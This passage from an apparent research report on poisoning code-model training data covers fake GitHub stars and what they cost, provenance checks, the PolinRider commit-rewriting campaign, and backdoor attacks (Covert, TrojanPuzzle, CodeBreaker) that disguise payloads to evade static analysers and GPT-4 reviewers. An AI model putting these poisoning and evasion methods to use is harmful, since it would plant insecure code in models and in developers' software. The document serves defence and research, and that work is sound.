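The best evidence on fake stars comes from He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. They call a star fake if somebody bought it, traded it or gave it for a reward. They used their tool, StarScout, to search GH Archive's records from July 2019 to December 2024, which contain 326 million stars.

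StarScout looks for accounts whose only activity is starring one repository, plus at most one other action in that repository on the same day. Sellers create throwaway accounts that fit this pattern, but the account of a real person who tries GitHub once and leaves can look the same. StarScout therefore ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them.

StarScout also looks for groups of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. Sellers of fake stars promise fast delivery, so the accounts they reuse have to act together. A group must include at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository must have received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Facebook used the same search algorithm against fake likes.

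Together, the two searches flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of those repositories had probably bought no stars, since sellers' accounts seem to star popular projects to look normal. The team therefore kept a repository only if over 10% of all its stars were fake and if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 fake stars that made up over half of that month's total. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

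No public list of fake stars exists to test against, so the team checked StarScout indirectly. StarScout found 81% of the 847 repositories and 76% of the 15,672 accounts in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. The deletion rate is better evidence that the repositories were malicious than that their stars were fake, because GitHub may have removed them for containing malware.

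The check also doesn't show how well StarScout detects small purchases, because every repository in the known campaign had more than 50 stars. The team set its cutoff at 50 because sellers often require orders of at least that many. A repository that buys just enough stars to pass a threshold of 5 or 10 would not appear among the 18,617.

### What the fake stars promoted

Fake stars were never more than about 1% of the stars given in a month, but they were concentrated in newly popular repositories. At the peak in July 2024, about 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake star campaign.

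Many of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that most of them contained malware. They also read a random sample of 299 surviving repositories. About 31% were spam or phishing, 20% were tutorials or demonstrations, and 15% were AI projects, some from start-ups that may have wanted to look popular. The team did not look for attempts to poison training data, which would be hard to recognise from starring records.

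The trade has continued. In December 2026, Antipov reported on a campaign against gamers that involved hundreds of thousands of stars (*Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, "A new malicious repository every 30 seconds").

### The price of passing a threshold

In July 2024 He and colleagues found seven sellers through a web search. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $1.62 per star, and minimum orders from 20 to 100 stars. If the minimum applies to each repository, the attacker pays:

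cost = repositories × max(threshold, minimum order) × price per star

For each threshold, the table gives the cost of buying stars from the cheapest seller. It covers the 25 repositories estimated earlier for the gibberish attack, the 50,000 for Hu and colleagues' strongest attack, and 250 repositories with one poisoned file each.

| Threshold | Stars bought per repository | 25 repositories | 250 repositories | 50,000 repositories |
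|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 20 | $60 | $600 | $120,000 |
| 50 stars | 50 | $150 | $1,500 | $300,000 |
| 500 stars | 500 | $1,250 | $12,500 | $2.5 million |

With the most expensive seller, getting 250 repositories past the three thresholds would cost $20,250, $20,250 and $202,500. Some bought stars also disappear. Saxena, writing on the networking site Peerlist, reports that engineers at the software company Dagster bought 1,000 cheap stars in 2023 and that 75% of them remained. At that rate, an attacker would need to buy about 667 stars to keep 500, which raises the $12,500 cost to about $16,700.

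A threshold of 5 or 50 stars is therefore a weak barrier to a small attack, but a more serious obstacle to a large one. Raising 50,000 repositories to 500 stars each would take 25 million stars, about four times as many as StarScout flagged in five and a half years. The attacker could need fewer stars by putting more files in each repository, since stars apply to the whole repository, but a builder could limit how many files it takes from each.

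Bought stars are much less effective than real ones at attracting people. In a model by He and colleagues of how many real stars repositories gained each month, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. The effect was positive for less than two months and about a fifth as strong as that of real stars. This is a correlation, and it might arise because inexperienced maintainers both buy stars and run projects that attract little interest.

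For *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), Shen and Sood bought 50 stars for each of 25 new Python packages in 2023 and asked acquaintances to star them too. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads or repository activity. But by the end of the ten-day campaign, the typical treated package had gained 69 more stars than the untreated ones, enough to pass a threshold of 50. A poisoner could therefore get a package past a crawler that uses such a threshold without persuading programmers to use it, as long as the stars last until the crawl.

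### What a threshold costs the model

Defenders who filter repositories by stars lose training data. In 2022 BigCode tested a minimum of five stars on its SantaCoder models, which had 1.1 billion parameters and were trained on Python, Java and JavaScript. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *SantaCoder* that over 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. The threshold cut the data by 69%, from 268 to 83 gigabytes. Raising it to 10 stars would have removed only another 5%.

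They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, for the same number of steps, and tested both on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The scores below are the share of problems that each model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

| Language | Data kept | HumanEval, all data | HumanEval, 5+ stars | MBPP, all data | MBPP, 5+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
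| Java | 33% | 35% | 30% | 54% | 49% |
| JavaScript | 25% | 33% | 30% | 64% | 59% |
| Python | 35% | 36% | 31% | 67% | 63% |

The filtered model was worse in every comparison, by 3 to 5 percentage points in these rounded figures (3 to 6 in the paper's text). It did slightly better at writing descriptions of Python functions, which the team attributes to the larger share of Python in its data.

The filtered model also repeated its data about three times as often during training, which might have hurt its performance. Ben Allal and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gap, because the two models' HumanEval scores diverged early in training.

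A later test in *OpenCoder* (2024) compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The one trained only on repositories with at least five stars again did worse, although it predicted its own training data better. The team attributes this to starred code being cleaner but less varied, and they found plenty of well-structured code that a star filter would discard. Both experiments used small models and short problems, so the penalty could be different for a large coding agent. Neither measured whether the filtered model wrote more secure code.

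A star threshold can make poisoning easier. If an attacker buys enough stars for every poisoned file to pass, a filter that removes 69% of the clean data roughly triples the poisoned share of the training data. This could help the Flask attack in particular, because many of the genuine Flask projects that use the safe call are small and have few stars.

### Other signs of a reputable project

Attackers can also fake a project's contributors and activity. Faking the number of contributors takes little effort. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a commit can name anyone as a co-author by email address, and GitHub does not notify that person. An attacker who copies a project can also copy its history and contributor list, as happened in the ZIP-file campaign. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes two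 such copies whose operators replaced the latest commit with an identical one every few hours, which made the projects look active.

Rules about contributors and commits also exclude many real projects. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) selected 33,319 repositories that had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits. Requiring all three would have left 3,703 (11%) and excluded one-person projects, even those with many stars and commits. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) began with repositories that had at least 10 stars. Requiring 352 commits and six watchers (users who subscribe to a project's notifications) then removed 68% of the 127,171 that had passed the earlier filters.

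Account age is harder to fake quickly. devtake's *Inside GitHub's fake star economy*, which summarizes another investigation, puts the price of an account with a five-year history and a few real repositories at about $5,000. One such account could publish all 250 poisoned repositories. If the builder accepted only one repository per account, the attacker would need 250 accounts, at a cost of $1.25 million. That would be a strong deterrent, but an attacker could register accounts and wait for them to age, or steal established ones. The rule would also exclude newcomers and most of the work of productive developers. There seems to be no published estimate of how much useful code it would exclude.

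A builder could instead require that other software packages depend on the project. Few repositories with fake stars would pass this test. Of the 738 published packages that He and colleagues linked to 229 such repositories, 70% had no other package depending on them. An attacker could publish extra packages that depend on the project, but a builder could count only well-established dependents. Download counts are easier to inflate. Shen and Sood used a script to raise the median count for a group of packages from about 20 to 100.

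However, a dependency rule would exclude most finished applications, because people run them rather than build other packages on them. An ordinary Flask website is an application, so the rule would discard much of the clean code that counteracts a planted Flask file.

OpenSSF Scorecard automatically rates a project's security practices, such as whether it has a security policy and whether someone reviews changes before they are merged. The owner controls many of these practices, so an attacker could probably earn a decent score with some setup work and a second account. One-person projects would lose points for lacking a reviewer, however good their code is. The score also describes how people run a project, so a well-run repository could still contain the unsafe Flask call.

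Combining signals helps because they measure different things. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025) notes that star counts do not correlate strongly with contributors, forks, commits or a repository's age. Mismatches between these signals can therefore reveal a fake. In November 2026 InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* listed the warning signs as a brand-new account and hundreds of stars with no watchers or releases. Sellers can adapt, and some may already have. About 7% of the accounts in He and colleagues' campaigns forked repositories almost as often as they starred them, which suggests that their operators sell both stars and forks.

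Cheng and colleagues built a rule-based detector for eight kinds of abuse on GitHub, including fake stars and false co-authors. It scored above 89% on every measure, but they tested it on only 392 cases, about half of them abusive. If only one repository in 100 were abusive, and a detector caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, only about one in 12 of its flags would be correct.

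### Reputation as a weight

Reputation is more useful for deciding how much to rely on a file, or how closely to check it, than for deciding whether to include it. A builder that makes five passes over its data could include files from obscure repositories in only one of them. If 250 of those files were poisoned, training would include 250 exposures to poisoned files instead of 1,250, and the builder would not have to discard any clean files. Nobody appears to have tested how much this would weaken a backdoor.

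Reputation can also help a builder who uses a content filter discard fewer harmless files. In the earlier example of a corpus of 10 million files, a filter caught 225 of 250 poisoned files but also flagged about 100,000 harmless ones. Suppose the builder deletes a flagged file only if its repository has no stars. If 40% of the harmless files come from such repositories, as in the SantaCoder data, the builder loses about 40,000 of them, or 0.4% of the corpus, and still removes all 225 poisoned files if the attacker bought no stars. The flagged files from starred repositories could go to a slower and more accurate check, which might also catch an attacker who did buy stars.

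He et al. suggest that GitHub give more weight to stars from active users or from developers who use the software. About 78% of the accounts in the fake star campaigns did almost nothing except star repositories, so their stars would count for little. Another 15% looked more realistic, with their own repositories and commits, and their stars would be harder to discount. An attacker might then need accounts like the $5,000 ones. Five would cost $25,000 and could star all 250 repositories, but it would look suspicious for the same five accounts to star every one.

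A corpus builder would struggle to do this with recent data. ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub* warns that since mid-2025 GH Archive has recorded almost nothing but pushes of new code, so most new stars are missing. GitHub introduced a new way to retrieve a repository's star history in 2026, but it gives trends without identifying individual users (Cuilty and Iyer, 2026, *From 2,500 requests to 24*). A builder could use the trends to spot a sudden burst of stars, or to count only stars that have lasted several months. Honest projects also get bursts when they become popular on social media, and telling these from fake bursts may require knowing who gave the stars. GitHub has that information, along with private evidence such as IP addresses, so it is much better placed than a corpus builder to discount fake stars.

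## File histories, hashes and signatures

A corpus builder needs a file's provenance to learn how it got into a repository and whether anyone has changed it since, because the repository's stars show little about either. Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, records much of this provenance automatically, including an author, a date and a message for every commit. Some of this record is hard to forge, but anyone who can write to the repository can make up the rest.

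### Old versions with known fixes

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) used version histories to find faulty files in The Stack v2. Git identifies each version of a file by a hash of its contents, and the hash changes if even one character does. The Stack v2 lists a hash for every file, so the researchers could trace files without reading any code.

They looked up the hashes in World of Code, a research collection that covers the histories of nearly all public repositories and holds more than 26 billion file versions. For each commit, the collection records the old and new versions of the files it changed. They classed a version as buggy if any commit that replaced it, in any project, had a message containing a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and as vulnerable if the message contained a CVE number, the public identifier of a known vulnerability.

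They did this for two training sets that BigCode had prepared from the corpus, one with over 600 programming and markup languages and one with 17. The counts below come from applying their sample percentages to each whole set.

| | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 583 million | 87 million |
| Versions with a newer version | 101 million (17.3%) | 8.9 million (10.2%) |
| Of those, replaced by a bug fix | 17.5 million (17.3%) | 1.3 million (14.4%) |
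| Of those, fix names a known vulnerability | 410,000 (2.4%) | 24,000 (1.9%) |

The last two rows are approximate because their percentages come from a sample of commits, which over-represents versions that many commits changed. A complete search of the smaller set found 19,944 versions with a fix for a known vulnerability, close to the estimate of 24,000. That is about one file in 4,400. The fixes covered 6,947 vulnerabilities. Many newer versions had been available for years, since the median date of the commits that introduced them was June 2020.

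The labels are rough. When Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 random "fix" commits, three were not clearly bug fixes. A commit that repairs one vulnerable file may also change harmless ones. In the sample for the larger set, the 845 commits that named a vulnerability changed 20,765 versions, an average of about 25 each, and probably not all of them were vulnerable. The method also misses any repair whose commit message doesn't mention the CVE number.

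The method's great strength is that it works across repositories. If one programmer ever replaced the unsafe call in a Flask file and described the change as a fix, the method would flag every identical copy of the old file. It also needs little storage, since 583 million 20-byte hashes take up less than 12 gigabytes.

But a newly planted file has no later fix to find. It would be among the 58% of versions in the larger set that nobody modified. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that these unmodified versions are little used and poorly tested, though they acknowledge having no direct evidence. Excluding them all would remove more than half the data.

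They also propose replacing outdated versions with newer ones automatically. This would remove many known flaws, but it could introduce new ones, because the method accepts a change made in any public repository. Somebody could copy a safe file, make it unsafe and call the change a fix. A builder could reduce this risk by taking updates only from the repository where it found the original file.

### How copying hides a file's origin

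The Stack v2 names the repository where its builders found each file, which is not necessarily where the file originated. Jahanshahi and Mockus compared that repository with the one where the same version first appeared in World of Code. About 15% of versions in the larger set occurred in more than one project. For two thirds of those, or 61 million files, the earliest project was not the one the corpus named. In 2.9 million cases, the earlier project had a restrictive licence, but BigCode had recorded the file as permissively licensed or unlicensed.

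Researchers at Delft University of Technology found the same problem more widely when they analysed 514 million files from the datasets behind 53 language models trained on code. About 38 million files (7%) were exact duplicates of code under strong copyleft licences, even though the builders had selected repositories by licence. The team also examined 171 million comments at the top of files, where programmers usually put licence notices. Some 16 million contained copyleft licences and another 11 million discouraged unauthorised copying, but the builders had relied on the repository's label.

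Both studies concern licence errors rather than poisoning, but they show how easily a file loses its connection to its author. Looking up the earliest appearance of the file's hash can help find the original project. However, World of Code orders appearances by commit date, and whoever makes a commit can choose its date.

### PolinRider's rewritten commits

PolinRider, a malware campaign that researchers link to North Korea, has exploited this weakness. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026) counted 675 infected GitHub repositories in March 2026 and 4,367 by July. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) gives a later count by Apiiro of at least 7,609 repositories belonging to 2,330 accounts. The attackers infected 2,040 of them between 27 October and 6 November. The total is close to FakeGit's,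 but FakeGit's operators mostly created new accounts, whereas PolinRider's took over real developers' projects.

The attackers first infect a developer's computer, for example through a fake job application that includes a programming task. The malware then adds malicious code to a commit the developer has already made, but keeps the author, message and date. It uses the developer's GitHub access to force-push the result, which replaces the branch's history instead of adding to it. In the project's log, the malicious code looks like something the developer wrote long ago.

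Old dates can therefore mislead investigators as well as filters. Some repositories in OpenSourceMalware's July count dated back to 2017, but according to the site, these were either legitimate projects that the attackers had recently compromised or copies with the malicious code inserted into their history.

*North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a recent wave of attacks on 375 repositories. The attackers hid a loader, a small program that fetches and runs further malware, in a helper package or a test configuration file. They were after passwords and cryptocurrency, and nothing suggests that they wanted to influence a model. But with the same access, an attacker could quietly replace a safe Flask call with an unsafe one. The project's stars, contributors and account age would be real, so the file would pass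 most of the reputation checks described earlier.

Git does not check the author's name either. GitHub explains in *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) that the author and committer fields "are just strings that the pushing client supplies". It has begun to record which logged-in account pushed each commit, initially in a limited preview for business customers. This would expose someone who used their own account to impersonate a maintainer, but not PolinRider, which pushed its commits with the victims' access, so GitHub would record the victim as the pusher.

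### What an earlier record would have revealed

Although PolinRider can keep a commit's author, message and date, it cannot keep the commit's ID. The ID is a hash of the project's files at that point, the commit's details and the ID of the commit before it:

ID(n) = H(files(n), author(n), dates(n), message(n), ID(n − 1))

Suppose a project has three commits and the malware changes a file in commit 2. Commit 2 gets a new ID because its files are different, and commit 3 gets a new ID because its ID depends on that of commit 2. Anyone who had saved the old ID of commit 3 could see that it was no longer on the branch. This check works only if the attacker cannot change the saved ID, so keeping it in the same GitHub account isn't enough.

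Software Heritage's crawlers visit repositories repeatedly and preserve each snapshot, even if the owner later rewrites the history. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive snapshots of 111 million repositories. In 1.22 million of them (1.1%), at least one commit from an earlier snapshot was missing from a later one.

A missing commit is weak evidence of an attack. Developers often tidy their commits before proposing a change, and 38% of the alterations were in pull requests. Only 11% were in main branches, where the files in corpora usually come from. Even if all 7,609 PolinRider repositories were added to the 1.22 million, they would be less than 1% of the total.

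A builder could narrow the search to old commits on the main branch whose files changed while the author, message and date stayed the same. Honest developers also produce this pattern, because Git's standard command for amending a commit keeps its author and original date. Rapaport and colleagues did not compare the metadata of commits whose files had changed, so this rule's false-positive rate is unknown. A builder could review the suspicious cases with GitHistorian, a tool they released that shows what changed in each altered history.

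The archive also has gaps. Of the roughly 310 million repositories and packages in the team's source data, 199 million had been visited fewer than two times, so the team had nothing to compare. If Software Heritage first visits a repository after the attack, its earliest snapshot already contains the malicious code.

GitHub may be able to fill some of these gaps. Brizinov's *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets* found that GitHub seems to keep commits indefinitely after a force-push removes them from a branch. Brizinov located these commits through a public log of pushes and searched them for leaked passwords. A corpus builder could recover the original version of a rewritten file the same way.

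Another independent copy may exist in a package registry, where developers publish finished software for others to install. In November 2026, attackers replaced the code of a library called antd-img-crop on GitHub, while the version on the npm registry stayed clean. The log of force-pushes revealed the replacement, according to *В npm чисто, в GitHub — загрузчик шпиона. Хакеры подменили код библиотеки antd-img-crop* ("Clean on npm, a spyware loader on GitHub") (Antipov, 2026). A builder that compared the two copies would also have noticed a difference, though published packages often differ from their source code for harmless reasons.

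### Signed commits

A developer can also sign a commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature covers the files, author, date and message, so a rewritten commit needs a new signature. Malware on the developer's computer could create one if the key is stored there, but not if the key is on a separate device that requires a touch for every signature. If a project's old commits had valid signatures last month and have none today, the builder has good reason to exclude the project until somebody explains the change.

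Few projects would give this warning, because most developers never sign their commits. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave et al., 2025) examined 50,328 important open-source projects on GitHub and found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and 72.1% of projects contained no signed commits. A corpus that required signatures would lose most of its code, and an attacker with a new account could still create a key and sign every commit.

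Signatures also make commit IDs slightly less reliable as labels. Ginesin (2026), in *Git Hash Chain Malleability*, showed that someone without the private key can produce a second version of a signed commit with the same files, the same details and a valid signature, but a different ID. GitHub marks both as verified. The technique cannot change the code, so it would not help an attacker tamper with a trusted file, but it could get a known malicious commit past a blocklist of commit IDs. The file hashes stay the same, so a builder can avoid the problem by blocklisting those instead.

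### Lists that change before the download

Hashes became a standard recommendation for training data partly because of an attack on image datasets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Several large datasets consisted of web addresses and captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the domains had expired, so an attacker could buy them and serve users different pictures from those the dataset's creators had seen. The team called this split-view poisoning and calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

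To prevent this, the dataset's creator publishes a hash of each item along with its address. The user hashes each item after downloading it and discards it if the two hashes differ. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Git has traditionally used an older function, SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. They had to construct both files together, though, and nobody has publicly shown how to match the SHA-1 hash of a file that somebody else has already written.

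The Stack v2 resists split-view poisoning because its list identifies files by hash and Software Heritage supplies the contents. A list of repository names alone would not give this protection. If a builder had drawn up such a list in mid-October 2026 and downloaded the latest versions in mid-November, the download could have included malware from any of the 2,040 repositories that PolinRider infected in between. If the list had also given a commit ID for each repository, the builder would have received the old version. If GitHub no longer supplied that commit, the download would have failed, which is safer than silently receiving the new version.

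Pinning files to exact versions also shuts out legitimate repairs. Some of the 101 million outdated versions in The Stack v2 are outdated only because their authors improved them, and a user who insists on the original hashes will never receive the improvements. A builder that refreshes its corpus gets the repairs along with any new tampering. It can use the hashes to find files that have changed since the last crawl and run its slower security checks only on those.

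A hash offers no protection if the file was bad when the creator recorded the hash. If the Flask file already contained the unsafe call, the hash only guarantees that every user downloads the same unsafe call.

### Unchanged, attributable or safe

Provenance helps a builder determine whether a file has changed and who published it, but not whether it is safe to train on, which requires other evidence.

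| Record | Has the file changed? | Who published it? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Detects any change since someone recorded the hash | No evidence | No evidence |
| Software Heritage identifier | Detects any change from the archived copy | The archive shows where it found the file | No evidence |
| Signed commit | Detects any change since the signing | Someone with access to the private key | No evidence |
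| Build attestation | Detects any change to the finished package | The repository and build service that produced it | No evidence |

A Software Heritage identifier for a file is the file's Git hash with a short prefix. It is more useful than a bare hash because the archive can supply the file and show when its crawler saw it. That date does not depend on what the committer entered. If the archive saved a file in 2019, an attacker cannot have first written it in 2026, regardless of the dates in the current commit log.

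A build attestation is a signed statement about how a package was made. It typically identifies the source repository, the commit and the service that built the package. This can expose a package that someone built from different code on their own computer, but not one that the official build process produced from malicious code or after attackers had taken over that process. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised release that had valid provenance on npm, yet stole login details and spread itself to other packages. Most files in a code corpus have no attestation because they come straight from repositories.

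A poisoned Flask file that an attacker uploads to their own account can have perfect provenance. The hash matches, the archive has a copy, the signature is valid, and the named author wrote the file. These records don't reduce the number of poisoned files that enter training data this way. They help mainly against attackers who alter other people's projects, which could be the more dangerous route because those projects already have good reputations.

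Provenance is also useful after an attack is discovered. A builder that has kept repository names and commit IDs can compare them with a list of infected projects and remove the matches before the next training run. The 7,609 PolinRider repositories equal about 0.003% of the 224 million that Hugging Face crawled for The Stack v3, so removing them all would sacrifice very little data. The list would still be incomplete. OpenSourceMalware considers its own count too low, partly because it cannot see repositories that their owners have deleted or made private, and a builder may have copied some of those while they were still public.

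### Official guidance and disclosure rules

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published guidance called *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, check hashes when they store or transfer it, and use digital signatures to authenticate later revisions. It also discusses split-view poisoning and recommends that dataset creators attach a hash to each item they list.

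The guidance is not legally binding. The builder of a code corpus can easily follow the advice on hashes, since Git has already computed them. Choosing reliable sources is much harder when the corpus contains 173 million repositories, most of them by people the builder knows nothing about.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, released in July 2025, companies name the large public datasets they used, give details of their crawlers, and list the domains that supplied the most scraped content. Larger companies have to list the top 10% of domains, while smaller ones can list fewer. Companies can give the total amount of data as a broad range.

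This gives outsiders more information than many companies used to provide, but very little about individual code files. A company that did its own crawl of GitHub could cover millions of repositories with a single entry for github.com, because the template does not require repository names, commit IDs or hashes. A developer who discovers that PolinRider rewrote their project could not tell from the summary whether a model was trained on the original version, the malicious one or neither.

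## Poison written to pass static analysis

Provenance cannot show whether code is safe, so a corpus builder also has to examine the code itself, and static analysers are the obvious tool. Researchers have published a series of attacks on code models since 2020, and most of the later ones are designed to evade the analysers that catch the earlier ones.

### How a static analyser reads a file

An analyser first turns the file into a tree that records its structure. In the Flask example, the tree shows a function containing a return statement, which contains a call that takes a template and some data. The tree omits spacing and comments. The analyser also reads the import lines to identify each function's library, and then compares the tree with a list of rules.

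A pattern rule matches code by its structure. Semgrep's rule for the unsafe Flask call finds places where a program uses the template engine directly, whatever the variables are named. Some rules also check a value, such as whether a program hashes a password fewer than 1,000 times, which makes the password easier to guess.

Pattern rules can raise many false alarms, because an unsafe function may do no harm if outsiders cannot control the data it receives. Taint tracking reduces these alarms. A taint rule lists sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and sinks, where that data could do damage. The analyser follows the data from line to line and reports a fault only if something from a source reaches a sink. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts analysers' rules for 247 vulnerabilities into those that match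 text, those that check constant values and those that follow data.

Taint tracking suits programmers who want few false alarms, but it can miss poisoned training data. Flask has one function that sends visitors files only from a given folder, and a more general function that does not check where the file is. For *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology made 2,800 poisoned files that used the general function instead of the safe one. Their taint rule flagged only 1,120 of them (40%). In the rest, it found no path from a visitor's input to the function and treated the call as harmless, but those files could still teach a model to choose the unsafe function.

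### Payloads in plain code

Schuster and colleagues did not try to hide their payloads. Their two completion models were GPT-2, with over 100 million parameters, and Pythia, which Microsoft used in an editor extension (unrelated to the open Pythia models in the poison-count experiments). They trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories, with 800 to 6,000 poisoned files for each attack.

After the attack, GPT-2 always suggested ECB first as an encryption mode, which it had never done before. An obsolete security protocol rose from 2% to 91% of its first suggestions, and a dangerously low number of password-hashing rounds rose from under 1% to 77%. Pythia was harder to poison, suggesting the obsolete protocol first in 40% of cases and never suggesting ECB first.

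The team did not test a static analyser, but later work shows that one would have been effective against this kind of poison. Aghakhani and colleagues' Semgrep test caught every plain poison file in the Flask example. The Karlsruhe team tried plain payloads for seven vulnerabilities, and its Semgrep rules, excluding the taint rule, flagged about 83% to 100% of the poisoned files. However, the defender needs a rule for the particular payload, and the Karlsruhe team had to write or extend the rules for five of the seven vulnerabilities.

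Schuster and colleagues instead tested two methods that do not need a rule and look for training files that produce unusual activity inside the poisoned model. They even gave these methods some of the attacker's files as examples. In the GPT-2 test with ECB, one method caught 86% of the poisoned files but also flagged 81% of the clean ones. In the best result from any test, a method caught every poisoned file but flagged 17.8% of the clean ones, which would be almost 1.8 million harmless files in a corpus of 10 million.

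### Documentation text and missing words

Aghakhani and colleagues designed two attacks to get past the Semgrep rule. The first, Covert, puts the whole poisoned program inside a docstring, the quoted text that documents Python code. An analyser ignores this text because it never runs, but a language model is still trained on it.

Covert's poisoned files still contain the complete payload, so a plain search of their full text would find it. The second attack, TrojanPuzzle, also leaves out part of the payload. Each poisoned file fills the gap with a random word that also appears elsewhere in the file. The model learns from many such examples to fill the gap by copying that word. When a programmer's file has the missing word in the right place, the model copies it and produces the real payload, which never appeared in full in the poisoned files.

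For each attack, the team made 160 poisoned files from ten originals and added them to a fine-tuning set. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload, averaged over four vulnerabilities and three passes through the data. Without poison, the smaller model averaged about 4%.

| Model and fine-tuning set | Plain payload | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
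|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 42% | 41% | 20% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 35% | 35% | 19% |

Moving the payload into documentation barely reduced the attack's success rate, while leaving out part of the payload roughly halved it. Doubling the clean data made little difference to TrojanPuzzle, and tripling it for the file-sending vulnerability also made no significant difference. This fits the pretraining experiments, in which the number of poisoned samples an attack needed was nearly constant.

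Extra passes through the data weakened the attacks, although the team had expected the model to learn the poison better with repetition. In the file-sending test, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 53% after two passes to 18% after ten, and the plain attack's fell from 73% to 45%. Training for up to five passes, as BigCode does, may therefore help an attacker less than expected, although the effect could differ in pretraining.

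Yan and colleagues point out that removing comments and documentation from the training data would defeat both attacks, but models learn from this text how to turn English descriptions into code. A builder could instead run the analyser on any documentation that is itself a valid program. This should catch Covert, but TrojanPuzzle's incomplete payload would still not match the rule.

For some payloads, a crude text search is an easy alternative. The unsafe Flask call appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories that Aghakhani and colleagues collected, and Yan and colleagues found it in only 10 of 432,243 Python files. A builder could delete every file that contains this form of the call, in code or in comments, and lose almost no training data. The general file-sending function appeared 504 times in the same repositories, and many of those uses may be harmless, so deleting every file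 that contains it would be harder to justify.

The rarity of the Flask call also seems to have protected the model. All three attacks did worst on this vulnerability, and Aghakhani and colleagues think this is because the payload hardly ever appeared in the model's earlier training data. This suggests that a payload familiar enough for a model to learn easily is also harder to filter out.

### Payloads rewritten by a language model

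Another weakness of Covert and TrojanPuzzle is that an analyser in the programmer's editor can recognise the complete payload once the model suggests it. CodeBreaker, the attack by Yan and colleagues, disguises the payload in both the training data and the model's suggestions. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite the payload so that it does the same thing but no longer matches the analyser's rule, then puts it in working code, so removing comments does not help. The poisoned model learns to suggest the disguised version.

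The team rewrote payloads for 15 vulnerabilities until three analysers (Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code) no longer flagged them. It then tested 50 versions of each payload on two analysers it had not used in the rewriting. SonarCloud missed at least 94% of the versions for each vulnerability it had a suitable rule for. CodeQL caught 38% of the versions for one vulnerability and 18% for another, but only about 6% on average. A builder who combines several analysers would therefore catch a few more payloads, though probably not enough to stop an attack with hundreds of files.

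To test the backdoor, the team fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 files, 160 of which were part of the attack. With a special comment as the trigger, the disguised Flask payload appeared at least once in ten suggestions for 25 of 40 prompts after the first training pass. The plain version appeared for 22, so the disguise did not make the payload noticeably harder to learn. A programmer is unlikely to type the attacker's comment, so a more realistic test used a Flask function that returns a page as the trigger. The payload then appeared at least once in 50 suggestions for about 39% of prompts.

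#### Review by a stronger model

A language model can judge what code does without a rule for every variation, so it might recognise a disguised payload. In an initial check, GPT-4 detected the payloads that had only been rewritten to pass the analysers. Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4 disguise the payloads further, and the GPT-4 reviewer missed 129 of 150. They also tested two other models on 30 vulnerabilities disguised to evade GPT-4, of which Llama 3 caught one and Gemini Advanced caught five.

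GPT-4 also raised many false alarms. The team wrote harmless snippets using two ordinary Python features that were common in its disguises. GPT-4 reported a vulnerability in all 20 snippets with one feature and in 13 of 20 with the other. Deleting everything it flagged would remove a lot of good code from the training data.

Much stronger models have come out since these reviewers, so the tests are poor evidence of how well a current model would do. A stronger reviewer also forces the attacker to change the code more, which can make the attack less reliable. The payloads disguised against GPT-4 differed more from the originals than those disguised only against analysers. The most heavily disguised Flask payload came out in working form 85% of the time, compared with 97% for the most lightly disguised one, partly because the longer payload sometimes exceeded the length limit for suggestions.

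#### Running the code

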